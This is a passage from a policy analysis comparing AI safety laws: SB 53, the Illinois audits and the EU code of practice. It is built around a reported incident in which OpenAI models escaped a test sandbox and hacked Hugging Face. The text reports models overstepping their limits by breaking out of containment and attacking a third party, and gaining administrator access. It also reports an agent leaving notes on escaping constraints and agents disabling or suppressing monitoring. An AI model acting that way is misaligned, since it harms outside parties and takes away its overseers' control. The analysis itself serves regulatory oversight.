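Suppose a large developer publishes a framework that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks but never mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes those weapons, so the Attorney General could argue that the framework does not comply. The developer might reply that it had nothing to assess because its models create no foreseeable risk of that kind. That reply would be stronger if the developer had tested the models.

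A gap in how the framework covers a listed catastrophe would be harder to challenge. If the framework includes tests of a model's knowledge of viruses but not of its ability to order DNA, the developer has still described how it approaches biological risk, and the act gives the Attorney General no standard for judging its choice of tests inadequate.

The ban on misleading statements would cover an omission only if the omission made one of the company's claims misleading. A company that had never tested its model for cyberattacks would mislead readers by announcing "we assessed this model for catastrophic risk and found no significant concerns", but probably not by claiming only that it had tested for biological misuse.

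The third route is to show that a developer broke a commitment in its own framework. For instance, xAI's June 2026 framework includes a process for finding other kinds of risk, so the company could violate the act by never carrying it out. If xAI carried out the process badly, the Attorney General would have to show that the framework committed the company to something better. A developer whose framework had no such process would not face a similar claim.

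None of these routes clearly covers a catastrophe outside the act's definition, such as a financial panic that a bank's AI system might cause by following its users' instructions. California's Attorney General has to prove a violation and, for most of these claims, that the risk was foreseeable and material. Under the British general duty, by contrast, once prosecutors had shown a material risk, the company would have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

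The state also gets limited information. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, which would help the Attorney General in a later investigation, but the act provides for no routine review of it. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The office has no express power to reject a summary or order further tests.

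The act's penalty section also does not give the Attorney General a way to make a developer repeat its assessment. California's general law on unfair business practices might let the state ask a court to order a new assessment, but the state would still have to prove a violation first.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 alleged that OpenAI had broken a promise. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking the act.

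According to the group, the framework required special safeguards for any model in that category, meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not seem to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. According to the safety report published with the model, the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, but had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

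The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because the company's previous, weaker model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI's framework meant and whether the company had looked hard enough for autonomy. Courts regularly answer the first kind of question about contracts, and a judge could settle it without knowing much about AI. The second question is much closer to the problem of a missing risk, but it mattered legally only because the framework made safeguards depend on the answer. If OpenAI had never mentioned autonomy, the Midas Project would have had no grounds for complaint.

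Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, similarly argued that the act demands little. In his view, a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it, and may change the plan when it needs to.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. That is a normal answer from a prosecutor, and OpenAI was entitled to a fair process. But the public could not tell whether the office had rejected the complaint, was pursuing it or had never opened it. Other developers also learned nothing about how to interpret an ambiguous promise, whereas a spice company can read the FDA's letters to its competitors.

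### What auditors are asked to check

Illinois will give its officials more information than California does. The National Law Review describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. From January 2028, auditors will check whether a developer complies with its safety framework. The developer must publish a redacted summary, and the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

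A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its framework, so a developer can pass even if the framework overlooks serious hazards. Suppose a framework promises eight tests, and the model has two serious hazards that none of them would detect. An auditor who confirms that the developer ran all eight properly can give the developer a clean report. A conscientious auditor might mention the missing tests anyway, and the state would then know about them, but the developer would not have broken its framework.

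A developer could also get a cleaner audit by promising less. If it commits to eight tests and runs seven, the auditor reports a failure, but if it commits to only five and runs them all, it passes despite having tested less. The same incentive leads company lawyers to prefer vague wording, and an outside audit report reinforces it.

The audit becomes more demanding if the framework promises an open-ended search for new risks. The auditor then has to decide whether the search took place, and can ask who took part, how long they spent and what happened to their findings. A legislature could also require the auditor to run a separate search with its own team. Comparing the two teams' lists would give a rough minimum estimate of what both had missed, and the state could ask specifically about any serious hazard that only the auditor had found.

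Under the EU's DSA, auditors already check platforms against the duties in the law as well as the platforms' own policies. Those duties include identifying systemic risks, so an auditor can, in principle, give a negative opinion because a risk assessment was incomplete. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that between the first and second years of these audits, positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 percent of the total, positive opinions with comments fell from 17 to 15 percent, and negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent.

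KPMG describes this as a steady improvement, but the same figures could also result from auditors becoming more lenient or platforms learning what auditors like to see. The figures also cover many duties besides risk assessment. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to avoid finding embarrassing omissions. In the Temu case, the Commission exposed the weak assessment with its own evidence, including products that testers had bought from the site.

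The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, could change these arrangements by requiring independent audits and setting a uniform national standard. Its audit duty would cover more of the country than Illinois's, but would have the same weakness if auditors checked developers only against the developers' own frameworks.

### Employees who notice the gap

An employee may know about an omitted risk long before an auditor arrives. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This high standard of proof gives covered employees strong protection.

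The act's whistleblower protections cover few employees, only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team who finds that managers cancelled a bioweapons test would probably qualify, but an engineer working on a chatbot's billing system who notices the chatbot giving dangerous advice about medication would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

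To be protected, the employee must also reasonably believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, or a violation of the act. A safety researcher who warned of a financial panic caused by models that were following instructions would meet neither condition. California's older whistleblower law gives employees wider protection when they report a breach of another law, but a developer that leaves an unlisted catastrophe out of its framework may not be breaching any law.

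Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. This could resolve many omissions before a model's release if directors are receptive to the reports.

### The regimes compared

The table applies the four requirements to each regime. California's main weakness is in the first column. More information or larger fines would do little to correct it, because the Attorney General would still have no general duty to enforce against a developer that missed a risk.

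| Regime | Duty that an omission breaches | Information | Yardstick of completeness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Ensure safety; make a suitable and sufficient risk assessment | Written assessments and inspections | Good practice; the employer must prove it could not reasonably have done more | Improvement and prohibition notices, prosecution |
| British offshore installations | Identify every major accident hazard | The full safety case, before operation starts | Reasonably foreseeable hazards, as HSE's specialists judge them | Refusal to accept the case |
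| US food facilities under the FDA | Identify known or reasonably foreseeable hazards | Written analysis and inspections | Illness data, scientific reports and experience | Warning letter, court action, suspension of registration |
| Large platforms under the EU's DSA | Diligently identify, analyse and assess systemic risks | Assessments, audits, formal requests and the Commission's own tests | Evidence about the platform's actual service | Fine and compulsory action plan |
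| Most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Documents and direct evaluation of the model | The act's definition of systemic risk, with few settled standards for particular hazards | Fine, required mitigation, restriction or withdrawal |
| Large frontier developers in California | No general duty; only a deficient document, misleading statement or broken promise | Published documents, summaries, incident reports and some whistleblowers | Mostly the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
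| Large frontier developers in Illinois, from 2028 | Much the same as California | The same kinds of documents, plus full audit reports | Mostly the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

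## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion under both approaches

In July 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well several of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the models in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models got out, and over about two and a half days, hundreds of AI agents running on them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and broke into its systems.

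OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, which the company never intended to release. According to KQED, OpenAI first said that the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

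### The list and the reporting duty

The attack matches two of the three kinds of incident in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the models evaded their developer's control. The legislature had thought of this kind of event, but reports of the attack mention no deaths or injuries and no damage near $1 billion, so the reported harm falls below the law's threshold.

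A catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm, so an attack that did little damage can still be evidence of one. If agents can spend two days inside one company's systems without their developer noticing, they might be able to do the same in a hospital network. OpenAI's framework therefore had to address this danger no matter how little Hugging Face lost.

The duty to report is narrower because it applies only to a "critical safety incident." The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines this as any of the following:

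- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour

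A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Only the item on deception can apply to an escape that hurts nobody and causes no catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the July attack triggered none of the state's disclosure rules.

British regulators learned about offshore safety partly from reports of gas leaks, most of which never became fires. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The act did not require OpenAI to report any of those episodes unless it injured someone, caused a catastrophe or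 met the test for deception. An office that received reports of all these episodes could have checked which safeguard failed most often.

There is a case for some reporting threshold. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and a small state office could waste its time on trivial reports. But a legislature can exclude trivial episodes without setting the threshold at a death, for example by requiring a report whenever a model accesses another company's systems without permission.

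The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its tests may never have anything to report. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. If the victim had been a company with weaker security, the attack might have gone unnoticed.

### The exception for evaluations

California's law makes an exception for safety evaluations only in its item on deception, so a model that kills someone during an evaluation still causes a critical safety incident. The exception covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning deception that subverts the developer's own controls. It is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running."

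OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. The exception plainly applies if testers tell a model to hide its work from a monitor to see whether it can. Whether it applies is much less clear when testers ask a model to attack a practice target and the model escapes the test environment. OpenAI could argue that testers who measure hacking with the safeguards off are inviting the model to defeat any controls it meets. But on that reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape by pointing to the test during which it happened.

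KQED reports that in an earlier test, in April, a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off system and report back. Mythos did so, then found a way to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape but not the internet access, so the line between requested and unrequested behavior could fall within a single episode.

OpenAI has a better argument that its models did not use "deceptive techniques" against it. Defeating a control doesn't always involve deceiving someone, as when a burglar forces a lock. OpenAI says its models communicated through unauthorized channels, which might count as concealment. But The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, so it is hard to argue that the model deceived a monitor.

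The press accounts may well be right that OpenAI had no duty to report the July attack, but the evaluation exception is a weak explanation. The distinction will matter in other cases. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this in ordinary work, the evaluation exception would not apply, and the remaining question would be whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

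### What OpenAI's framework had identified

A framework under SB 53 has to cover a developer's internal use of its models, so it should have dealt with tests like this one. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, less than two months before the attack, and it covered cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI describes its practices in this document and the older Preparedness Framework.

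People at OpenAI had also considered the more specific hazard. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what would happen when models could cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, lists more recent warnings: one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and in earlier tests staff found that monitoring systems had been disconnected.

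The commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were weaker than its list of hazards. Most of the protection applied at release, and the danger in July arose before then. OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but the framework required such safeguards during development only once a model reached "Critical." A research model below Critical that nobody planned to release could therefore be tested without triggering either commitment, although the framework also called for security controls at High.

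In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its framework under SB 53, failing to follow them would violate the act even though the attack itself was not reportable. As of mid-November, OpenAI had not conceded this and no court had ruled on it.

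The incident is therefore a poor test of whether developers omit hazards. The legislature had named this kind of attack, and OpenAI's framework covered it. The failure came later, in deciding how likely an escape was and what to do about it, as with the fire risk in the Nimrod's hazard log. A longer statutory list would not have helped, nor would merely requiring OpenAI to write the hazard down.

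A requirement that OpenAI justify its precautions might have helped. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 percent more computing. To justify omitting that monitoring under the British test from *Edwards*, a company in OpenAI's position would have to prove that the burden of the extra computing was grossly disproportionate to the risk. That would be hard to prove if the company accepted the same burden a few weeks later, as OpenAI did.

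This comparison is somewhat unfair because it relies on hindsight. Astra's cyber capabilities also gave OpenAI another reason to spend the money, though OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack. But SB 53 gives nobody the power to ask the question before a test begins. The case is evidence that a duty to describe one's approach can leave a known hazard badly controlled. It doesn't show how a developer would behave if a competent regulator had to accept its test environment first, because California has no such regime. One attack also can't show how many escapes OpenAI's existing precautions prevented.

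### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026). In August it paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the incident and the findings about Astra made its work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training more urgent. The company also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

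It is uncertain how much of this the attack caused. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

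### Officials turn to older laws

In a letter dated August 3, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. California's attorney general was not among them, and the letter does not rely on SB 53. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents in 11 categories and to ensure that no whistleblower faced retaliation.

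The letter also included a request for OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Stopping these tests would make it harder for OpenAI to identify hazards, because developers use them to learn what a model can do before customers have it. A permanent ban would protect outsiders from harm caused by the tests, but they could still be harmed by a model released without testing. A conditional pause is more sensible because OpenAI would have to demonstrate safety before resuming, much as an offshore operator must. But this was only a request, and there was no inspectorate to judge the demonstration.

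California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing Politico, reports that he was watching the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed an agreement with him that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. His office served a subpoena around the end of September, as part of what the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) calls a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents.

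On November 16, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet.

IBTimes UK reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The other remedies matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct, and it wants a judge to order changes to how the company works, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for.

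OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint of unequal treatment has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI. Those disclosures also make it harder for any developer to call the next escape unforeseeable.

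The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A subpoena can obtain far more information than the summaries developers send under SB 53, but a company can resist it for months. In late 2026, the case still rested on untested allegations.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbots, alleging among other things that they give dangerous medical advice. SB 53's list does not include that harm, while the July attack was a listed type of harm but fell below the threshold. In both cases officials relied on laws that apply to any business.

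### OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend the act it had earlier lobbied against. The changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

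SB 53 already applies to unreleased models in one respect, because frameworks must cover internal use. The proposal would add a concrete duty to monitor these models. That would also make the reporting deadline more useful, since a developer that monitors its tests will discover more incidents.

Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the specific request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. But he found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny." Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting commonsense rules. He noted that some of those now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

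Darren Kimura, who runs a company specializing in AI control systems, objected that the cost of monitoring could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If the duty applied only to large frontier developers, the smallest rivals would be exempt.

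The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico doubted there was time to pass it. Governor Newsom later signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports these measures but does not link either bill to OpenAI's proposal.

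The proposal's definition of a serious incident also closely follows the July attack. It covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. An agent that wiped a hospital's appointment system without reading any records might fall outside it. An attack on the developer itself would too, although the state alleges that OpenAI's agents have already gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

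## Laws that combine a list with a duty to look further

If a legislature writes each new rule in response to the last incident, its rules will probably not cover the next one. But a general duty to look for hazards changed little at West, where no routine of written analysis accompanied it. The EU tries to avoid both problems by naming four risks that developers must always assess and requiring them to search for others.

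These rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter explains how a developer can meet the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The act presumes that this duty applies to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

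### How the EU code makes developers search

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. A developer that signs the code must count four "specified systemic risks" as identified for every covered model, whatever it thinks of the model's abilities:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
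- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these four items a "mandatory floor." They are broader than SB 53's list in some respects. None requires a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and the cyber item also covers help for human attackers, which SB 53's does not.

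To search for other risks, the developer first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on about a dozen examples in the code, including major accidents, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. It must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

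The developer must also gather information from outside the model. The code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, market analyses, forecasts, expert interviews, and surveys or consultations with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. Consultations could reach, for example, a stalking victim who immediately sees what a shared calendar reveals. But the code only suggests these methods, so a developer could review the literature without consulting any victims.

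Next, the developer examines each candidate's nature and sources. The code lists 37 possible sources, including a model's ability to use tools and its tendency to collude with other models. A team could work through them much as a HAZOP team works through the ways a flow can go wrong. A candidate counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale. Many candidates, possibly including the chatbot that helps patients stop their medication, will fail the first condition.

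For each risk that remains, including the four specified ones, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some of the tests must be open-ended and look for unexpected behaviour. The code requires these tests for risks the developer has already identified, but a tester studying manipulation may still notice something else.

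The developer has to describe its search in a report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, but the code does not expressly require it to name the risks it considered and rejected or explain why it rejected them. The report may therefore omit those risks, just as it will omit any that nobody thought of.

### Signatories and non-signatories

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the code when it came out, while Meta said it would not sign (CSET, 2025). Anthropic welcomed the code as a baseline for holding companies accountable. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the document it keeps under the code.

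CSET explains that regulators will presume that a company complies with the act if it follows the code, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. But according to the code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

A company that does not sign the code is still bound by the act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Meta, which did not sign, therefore has something close to a pure hazard identification duty, with no official list of four risks. But CSET expects the code to indicate how thorough other methods should be. If Meta's framework has no separate domain for manipulation, the AI Office can ask why, and Meta will have to give a reason other than not having signed.

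### Whether anyone has added a fifth risk

The five leading developers' public frameworks contain no risk domain that clearly falls outside the code's four. Several companies also track models that automate AI research, which the code includes under loss of control.

The frameworks have changed mainly by adding risks already on the code's list. When Anthropic announced its SB 53 framework, just before the act took effect in January 2026, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The March 2026 version also covers manipulation. xAI added manipulation in June. It also has a new process for identifying other risks, but has not publicly added any risk domain found that way.

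This is only moderate evidence that developers are not searching. They give the AI Office fuller documents than they publish, and a developer could search honestly and find nothing that passes the code's three tests for a systemic risk. But the public can't tell whether a developer searched and found nothing or didn't search at all.

### Other ways to combine a list and a duty

An official minimum, like the EU's four risks, settles in advance whether a developer must assess a particular danger, but someone has to keep it up to date. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency changes in rare cases. Without scheduled reviews, a missing risk could stay off the list for as long as ammonium nitrate has.

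Another option is a guidance list from which a company may depart if it gives reasons. The EU code already lets signatories replace a listed cybersecurity measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, provided they justify the choice to the AI Office. A regulator could publish a list of 30 hazards on the same terms. The developer of a text-only model could then dismiss voice cloning in one sentence, but a developer that left out manipulation would have to give a reason that the regulator could dispute.

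A duty to justify every exclusion goes further, because it also covers hazards that the company's own staff suggested. SaferAI found that few developers explain their exclusions voluntarily. But a company can avoid explaining an exclusion by never writing the candidate hazard down, so the law also has to supply some candidates. The code's dozen examples would be a manageable start. The MIT database of more than 1,000 risks would be too long, since even one paragraph on each would produce a book-length document that few people would read.

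A regulator could also base the minimum on the hazards that a company's peers have identified. Suppose one developer assesses weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, another assesses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a third assesses weapons and financial panics. Under this rule, each would have to address all five hazards or explain why any it left out did not apply to its models. The scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could learn a lot from one another.

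The AI Office could set up such a system fairly easily, because signatories send it unredacted frameworks and must consider risks it tells them about. The office could pass on a hazard without naming the company that found it. A peer minimum still can't include a hazard that every company has missed. It also gives companies a shared interest in keeping their lists short.

Incident reports can also add to the list. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, including mental health, within 15. When they next identify risks, they must also take into account incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. After the attack on Hugging Face, a signatory with a comparable model would have had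 to include that kind of escape in its assessment.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. The experts rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information most effective across several kinds of risk, with 70 to 91 percent agreement. The survey measured opinion, not results. American officials barely changed their lists of reactive chemicals despite decades of reports about them. A law could counter that inertia by adding a hazard automatically after a set number of serious reports, unless the regulator published reasons for leaving it off.

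### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues offer a way to decide when a hazard should move from a general duty to a specific rule. A rule that prescribes a test gives developers certainty and is easier to enforce, but it can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, adapts better but costs more to enforce. They treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, and each requirement can have its own place on it and move over time.

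They advise policymakers to start with principles under close oversight and to urgently build up the regulator's expertise. They think the law should then probably become more rule-based. Their reasons include that frontier AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

By late 2026 those reasons applied to some hazards more than others. After several companies' models escaped during hacking tests, a legislature knew enough to require developers to isolate and monitor such tests. Nobody had an equally good test for manipulation, so a principle still made more sense for that hazard. A law could add hazards to its list one at a time as knowledge improved.

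The advice depends on oversight from the start, and SB 53 provides little. If nobody can reject a company's framework, the principles-based period may let companies set their own terms.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as one of the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. It recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws but says the act should not be the final legislation on the subject. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

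An evaluator can only check claims that are specific enough to be wrong. For finding risks the developer missed, the most useful details would be whom it consulted, which candidate risks it considered and why it rejected some of them. More detail about its tests for a risk it had already identified, such as nerve agents, would not help anyone notice a missing one.

Eight days after the Carnegie report, Governor Newsom released recommendations that go further towards rules. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. These are only proposals. The baseline could be a list of hazards, a list of tests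 or a required search method, but only a search method would help much with dangers nobody has named.

### Large-scale manipulation under four designs

Suppose a political consultancy uses a model to hold private conversations with two million voters in the six weeks before an election. The model tells each voter whichever false story seems most likely to keep them from voting. If it succeeds with 1 percent of them, 20,000 votes are lost, which is enough to change a close result without injuring anyone or damaging property.

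A **closed list** covers manipulation only if the legislature thought to include it. Anthropic (2026) proposed a law under which developers would test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks" and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists these risks as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates its own research. The agency would be much stronger than anything in SB 53, but developers would not have to test for manipulation. If the list included manipulation, this design might work better than the other three, because the agency could act without first arguing about whether the risk counted.

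Under **SB 53**, the developer does not have to mention the risk in its framework, because election lies are not on the act's list, the consultancy directs the campaign, and the harm is far below the thresholds. However, OpenAI's single document for California and the EU covers manipulation, so California's Attorney General could argue that OpenAI must keep any promise in it. OpenAI could reply that the passages on manipulation are there only for the EU. Those passages promise too little for the dispute to matter much.

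A **pure duty** to identify hazards covers manipulation, because researchers and companies have discussed it for years and a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. The developer would have to find out how persuasive the model is and who might use it to manipulate people, and then choose precautions. It might instead conclude, as OpenAI did in 2025, that persuasion does not belong among its most serious risks. The regulator would then have to show that this judgement was inadequate, perhaps by running its own tests, and the election could be over before they settled the dispute.

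The **EU code** makes that argument unnecessary because manipulation is a specified risk. A signatory must write scenarios for it, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. The code lets developers use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks.

OpenAI's public framework falls short of this. It has tiers and estimates of severity and probability for the other three risks, but not for manipulation, which it calls "exploratory." The company prefers to monitor for influence operations after release, but the code also requires testing beforehand. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published. On the public evidence, OpenAI included manipulation in its framework because of the EU's list but has not yet assessed it properly.

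None of these laws names the financial panic that could follow if thousands of banks used the same model to manage their cash. The designs would treat that risk as follows:

| Design | What the developer must do about the panic |
|---|---|
| Closed list | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Nothing, because the model follows instructions and commits no crime |
| Pure duty | Assess the risk if it is reasonably foreseeable, which may take someone who knows banking |
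| EU code | Consider the risk as a candidate, since the examples include economic security, and assess it fully if it passes the three tests for a systemic risk |

Under the code, the developer's best argument for leaving the panic out would be that much simpler trading software can also make banks act in unison, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Unless the developer had written this argument down, the AI Office could not judge whether it was fair or merely convenient.

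### Three objections to combined designs

Critics can argue that a list meant as a minimum soon becomes the maximum, because companies hire specialists in the listed risks and outsiders build tests for them, until any other risk looks like a distraction. For example, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public index that grades models using existing safety benchmarks, sorted under the EU code's four categories. A developer that found a risk outside those categories and dealt with it well would get no credit in the index.

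The evidence from company frameworks supports this objection only in part. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues marked down on unknown risks predate the code, so its list can't be the main cause of that gap. The code persuaded or obliged several companies to add manipulation as a risk, and a minimum list seems to raise standards for the risks it names. For companies to look beyond the list, a regulator has to examine how they searched and ask about the risks they considered and rejected. The code reduces the incentive to find nothing by making an added risk somewhat less burdensome to assess than a specified one, since the developer may use other criteria where measurable tiers don't suit the added risk.

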